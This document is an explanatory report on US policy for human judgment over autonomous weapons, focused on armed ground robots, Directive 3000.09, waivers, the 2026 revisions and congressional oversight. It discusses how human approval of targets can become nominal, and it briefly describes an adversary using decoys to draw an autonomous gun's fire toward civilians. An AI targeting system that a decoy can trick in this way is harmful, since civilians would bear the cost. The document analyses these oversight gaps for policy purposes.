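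Even if soldiers check each target as carefully as before, targeting software can change a war by producing more targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats this increase in scale and speed as separate from the software's influence on each decision. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the work that disappeared was probably data handling, but there are also far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong.

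### When an approval is a real decision

The Patriot accidents, the debate over ATLAS and the workload example point to four conditions. The last column compares them with the directive's January 2023 text.

| Condition | What it means for an RCV's gunner | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough seconds to examine each target | Sets no minimum |
| An independent view of the scene | Information that the targeting software did not choose | Has no such rule |
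| Knowledge of how the software fails | Practice on cases the software gets wrong | Requires training in the weapon's capabilities, and controls that trained operators understand |
| Power to refuse | Waiting or refusing is as easy as approving, and commanders accept it | Requires an operator's selection for semi-autonomous weapons, but does not address pressure to approve |

A tank crew using ATLAS was better placed than an RCV gunner to check a target independently of the software. ATLAS's engineers pointed out in 2019 that the crew could put their heads out of the hatch to look and listen. An RCV gunner usually has only the robot's cameras, which the software also relies on. The operator of the Ukrainian robot that guarded an intersection had a better check than that, because drones confirmed each threat before the gun fired.

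The gunner also needs to see what the software rejected. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who picks the wrong target from several on the screen and one who sees only the "best" target because software has already filtered out the others. A gunner shown only one target can check whether the truck on the screen looks hostile, but can't notice that the software passed over a more likely enemy or another interpretation of the same image.

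The directive covers knowledge better than the other conditions. It requires controls to make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, and this addresses the mistake behind the F-18's loss. Hawley also wants crews to accept that the system is fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on "tough cases" instead of rote drills.

Whether a gunner refuses a proposed target depends partly on screen design. Scharre told Breaking Defense that gunners would probably shoot when they shouldn't if the screen marked objects with bright red cross-hairs. He said yellow marks and the threat of a court-martial for every dead civilian would make them cautious. That threat could also make them too cautious, since people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. It is also unfair to punish a gunner who had five seconds and one blurred picture.

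An approval rate alone can't show whether soldiers are really deciding. If 98% of the software's proposals are right, a soldier who checks perfectly approves 98 of every 100, only two fewer than a soldier who approves everything without looking. In an exercise, testers could add known false targets and count how many the gunner refuses while several robots are running and the radio is busy. The directive requires realistic testing but no measurement of this kind.

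### How aids can improve a soldier's judgment

Don Reago, who ran the Army laboratory behind ATLAS's target recognition, described the system as "a second set of eyes", like an extra soldier in the tank. Scharre compared it to a blind-spot monitor in a car. That comparison works if crews still search for targets themselves, as drivers still check their mirrors. ATLAS's engineers intended this and expected crews to train mainly on searching with their own eyes.

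Software that handles the gun can give the soldier more time to think, if the Army doesn't use all the time saved to fire faster. Software could also help a gunner refuse a shot by warning of a possible ambulance or showing two competing labels for a vehicle. Russell objected to a human waiting for the machine to identify targets. To avoid this, the screen could have the gunner label an object before showing the software's label, as the West Point experiment did.

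Hawley, who had predicted the Patriot accidents, still supports a high level of automation against a mass of incoming missiles, because people approving each shot would be overwhelmed. Drones attacking an RCV could overwhelm them too. Against slower targets such as trucks, the Army could use the time it saves to keep a commander as a second checker, as Wingman did, instead of giving both jobs to one person. The reporter who tried ATLAS also doubted that the two jobs should be merged, because a crew with feeds from drones, robots and satellites may need someone whose only task is to make sense of them.

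## Whether the requirement for human judgment can be waived or rewritten

The Department of Defense can change the requirement for human judgment by itself, because the requirement comes from a directive rather than an act of Congress. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the January 2023 version that replaced it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text seems to have appeared by 4 December, so the 2023 version was probably still in force then.

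### What kind of rule it is

A directive is an order to the department's own staff. The Department of War's *DoW Directives* lists more than a hundred, on subjects from passports to the law of war. The department could halt an Army programme that skipped the senior review Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous gun, but it could also drop the review from the directive and let the gun go ahead without it. If a statute required the review, the department would need both houses of Congress to pass a repeal and the president to sign it.

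Human Rights Watch noted when the 2023 text came out that it was valid only for a limited period, so the department would have had to review it even without the president's order.

### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary can also waive the text's main check, the senior review, without rewriting it. According to the Congressional Research Service, this is allowed in the event of "urgent military need". That one decision then replaces the six approvals that a robot choosing enemy vehicles to attack would otherwise need.

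Suppose a brigade overseas keeps losing the links to its RCVs, and its commander asks for a mode that lets the guns select enemy armour after a link fails. Engineers have a version that works on a range at home. If the deputy secretary accepts that the need is urgent and waives the senior review, the Army could send that version to the brigade. The directive's rules on design, testing and human judgment would still apply, but the senior reviewers normally verify that an autonomous weapon follows them. Without that review, the Army would largely be verifying its own compliance.

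A sensible reason for a waiver is that a months-long review could leave soldiers without a weapon they need next week. But supervised guns that defend a robot against drones are already exempt from the review, so for ground robots the waiver matters most for guns that select trucks, tanks or people as targets. It is not publicly known whether a deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver.

### What the department must report to Congress

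Congress has not written the directive's rules into law, but it has ordered the department to report on them. The three reporting requirements are in successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set military policy.

| Law | What the department must report |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 act, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
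| Fiscal year 2025 act, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026 act, section 1061 | Any waiver under the directive |

The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver provision among the notable AI measures in the 2026 act. A deputy secretary could otherwise have waived the review without Congress hearing of it.

None of these laws gives Congress a veto. The department can change the directive first and explain afterwards, and members who object would have to hold hearings, cut funds or pass a law. If a new text exempted more weapons from senior review, as the 2023 text did for guns that defend uncrewed vehicles, those weapons would need no waiver, so the department would have no waivers to report for them. Congress would learn of the wider exemption only once, when the department reported the change to the directive.

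### What is publicly known about senior reviews

The department has not publicly identified any weapon that went through senior review, and there is no public sign that a ground robot did. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the process. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

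The lack of public information about waivers for ground robots has an ordinary explanation. In the Army trials with public accounts, people chose the targets, and the Army stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) before production. Tests, such as the June 2026 test of "weapon autonomy" software, do not count as fielding.

Just Security reports that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous could act autonomously, and that policy alone keeps them in the semi-autonomous category. If a robot's gun were one of these weapons, it would already have everything it needed to choose targets. A new policy could then change what the gun does without any new engineering, and perhaps without a new purchase that would draw attention to the change.

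### From "any lawful use" to a presidential order

The changes of 2026 began on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That month's AI strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI", the department's name for its safety programme. The term now includes using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

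US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and no treaty specifically regulates them. Using a robot that chooses its own targets could therefore be lawful if it can comply with the law of war. The January order did not change Directive 3000.09, but Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

In February and March, Anthropic turned down contract changes that would have removed its limits on two uses of its models, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Amodei, who accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but considered today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Liang calls the Pentagon's response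 "unprecedented coercive actions". By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline that ran alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The dispute has little direct bearing on armed ground robots. Software that recognises a truck in an image is much more specialised than a frontier model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The Army can buy recognition software from a company that has no objection. The episode does show how little a supplier's terms can restrict the department. Anthropic could refuse to let its own models run such a weapon, but it had no say over other companies' models.

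In April the department approved the targeting doctrine that foresees completely autonomous systems. On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden years. The memorandum requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", DefenseScoop reports.

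The yearly review may matter more than the first rewrite. Ten years passed between the original directive and its 2023 reissue, long enough to design, test and field a weapon under one set of rules. With yearly reviews, the rules could change between the start of a robot's development and the decision to field it. The department could quickly restore a rule for lost communication links if a trial went badly, but it could also loosen the rules gradually, through changes that each seem too small to oppose.

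### Whether a new text exists

On 13 August 2026 the Department of War list still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and recorded no numbered changes or related memos. The list predates the deadline by three weeks, so it shows only that the department had not finished revising the directive early. Officials were still revising the text in late September, and no announcement or news report of a new version seems to have appeared by 4 December.

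The department more likely missed its deadline than made a change quietly, though a quiet change is possible. The list marks several directives, including one on defense against small drones, as open only to people with a department certificate, but it still shows their titles and dates. The 2024 law would also require the department to tell the defense committees of a change within 30 days.

### Senator Gallego's objections

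A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about it. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how a change might endanger American troops, and he pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also asked how the department would reduce the dangers if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgment.

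His most distinctive argument is that an enemy would have a reason to make an American weapon kill civilians in a country that hosts US forces, because that country's government might then close its bases or airspace to them. An RCV that chose its own targets would be an obvious weapon to use this way. Someone who had learned what its software takes for an armoured vehicle could park a decoy beside a busy road to draw its fire towards civilians.

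Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He asked about friendly fire, and whether the department had studied this kind of provocation and briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation for developing such weapons, has staff responsible for preventing harm to civilians.

He wrote the letter before anyone outside the department could have seen a new text, so it is not evidence that the revision will weaken anything. It is useful as a list of things to check when the text comes out.

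### Tightening the definitions

A Just Security article also calls for revision, but only for firmer definitions, with the rest of the framework left alone. For an armed ground robot, the most useful change would be to judge a weapon by what it can do, as the UN expert group does, instead of by what its makers intend. A robot with a locked target-selection function would then need senior review. Reviewers would have more weapons to examine, and companies might remove useful tracking software just to avoid review. The department could limit these problems by asking only whether someone can unlock the function without rebuilding the gun.

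Better definitions would not satisfy everyone. Human Rights Watch judged the whole 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The case for faster approval

In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth said military AI will be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people want. KJZZ quotes him as calling it unacceptable that the department's committees take months or years. Officials have said the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A US white paper of March 2018 argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

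The counter-drone memo he signed in September suggests what faster approval might look like. It shortens reviews and changes how officials decide. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Approvers should give interim permission when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and each branch of the department should accept clearances another has already given. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation.

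The memo's approach is reasonable for weapons used against drones but would work less well for a robot that selects trucks as targets. A senior reviewer now approves a weapon only after the Army has shown that it meets the criteria, whereas under the memo's approach an official who refuses approval would have to justify the refusal. Interim approval also relies on good tests, yet the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

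On 1 October, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and several other machines by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A vehicle that drives itself may still leave firing to a person, but if any of these vehicles has an autonomous gun, the Army will need its approvals by the end of that fiscal year, 30 September 2028, under whatever version of the rules is in force after the yearly reviews.

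The planned Autonomous Warfare Command should begin work by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The officials setting up the command wrote that if Congress passes no legislation for it, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority.

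### What the Senate's bill would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to take part of the rule out of the department's hands. Its draft of the 2027 defense act, which it finished on 10 June, would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also give the phrase more content than the directive does. Liang lists what an autonomous weapon would need:

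- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to follow what it is doing
- a way for people to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a database of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful for ground robots, because there is little public data on how often their software goes wrong.

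Supporters of the draft language are not trying to stop autonomous weapons, and the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

It is uncertain how the draft would treat a jammed robot. A bill text on Coons's website, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), would have personnel "consistently monitor any deployed" autonomous weapon that uses AI. Nobody can monitor an RCV whose link has failed, so on a strict reading the gun would have to stop choosing targets. The committee's list could be easier to satisfy, since the Army might argue that a robot *allows* supervision if soldiers can supervise it whenever the radio works. The fail-safe requirement is also ambiguous. It might mean that the gun goes safe when the link drops,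 or only that a soldier can take over again once the link returns. Congress could settle the matter with a sentence like the one the department deleted in 2023.

S. 4697, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. This definition would make it harder for officers to blame one another after a robot fired on the wrong target.

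The House committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves the details to the department. The two chambers must agree on one text and had not done so by early October. If the House version prevails, the department will keep the power to decide what human judgment requires.

### The Accountability Office's survey

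Someone has to make programmes follow the requirement, whatever its wording. GAO's October 2026 study is the best recent evidence of how the department treats rules it can rewrite or ignore, although it covers a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

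| Subject | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| An oversight body | Nine had set one up or begun to |

One of the ten projects was for AI sensors to help the Army's planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle spot and track drones, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF. None of the published accounts mentions an armed ground robot.

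The ten projects are among 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned that the results do not show what is typical. The officials were also describing their own work, and did so before Hegseth's January strategy. An answer of "none identified" on risks could mean that a project had no risks or that nobody had looked for them.

GAO's findings about the people who enforce the guidance are firmer, because they come from staffing and planning records. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing,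 but had done neither by 22 October. The guidance has lost much of its force without being repealed. The senior review of weapons is harder to neglect because it has named officials and required approvals, but its reviewers also rely on staff with time to check what they are told.

### Which safeguards would survive a change of policy

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
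| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive | A new directive, unless Congress makes the phrase law |
| Senior review | Directive | A new directive, a wider exemption or a waiver |
| Realistic testing of a weapon's autonomy against an adapting enemy | Directive | A new directive |
| Responsible AI tenets | Department memo | Another memo, or too few staff |
| A supplier's limits on use | Contract | An "any lawful use" clause, or another supplier |
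| Reports to Congress | Statute | An act of Congress; the yearly report ends in 2029 |
| Distinguishing fighters from civilians | Law of war | No decision of the department |
| A gun that cannot fire without a soldier's signal | The robot's design | An engineering change |

The department could not by itself set aside the law of war or the requirement to report to Congress, but neither requires a soldier to choose each target. The law forbids attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine selects the target, but it leaves the Army to work out how a robot would tell civilians from fighters. A few members of Congress would learn from the reports that the rules had changed.

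The last row gets less attention than the directive, though it may protect people better in the first months after a change of policy. If a robot's gun switches to safe whenever the radio fails, as in Kongsberg's patented design, a new directive would not make it fire under jamming until engineers had altered the control system and the Army had tested it and refitted its vehicles. If only a software setting keeps the gun from choosing its own targets, the Army could change that setting in an afternoon.
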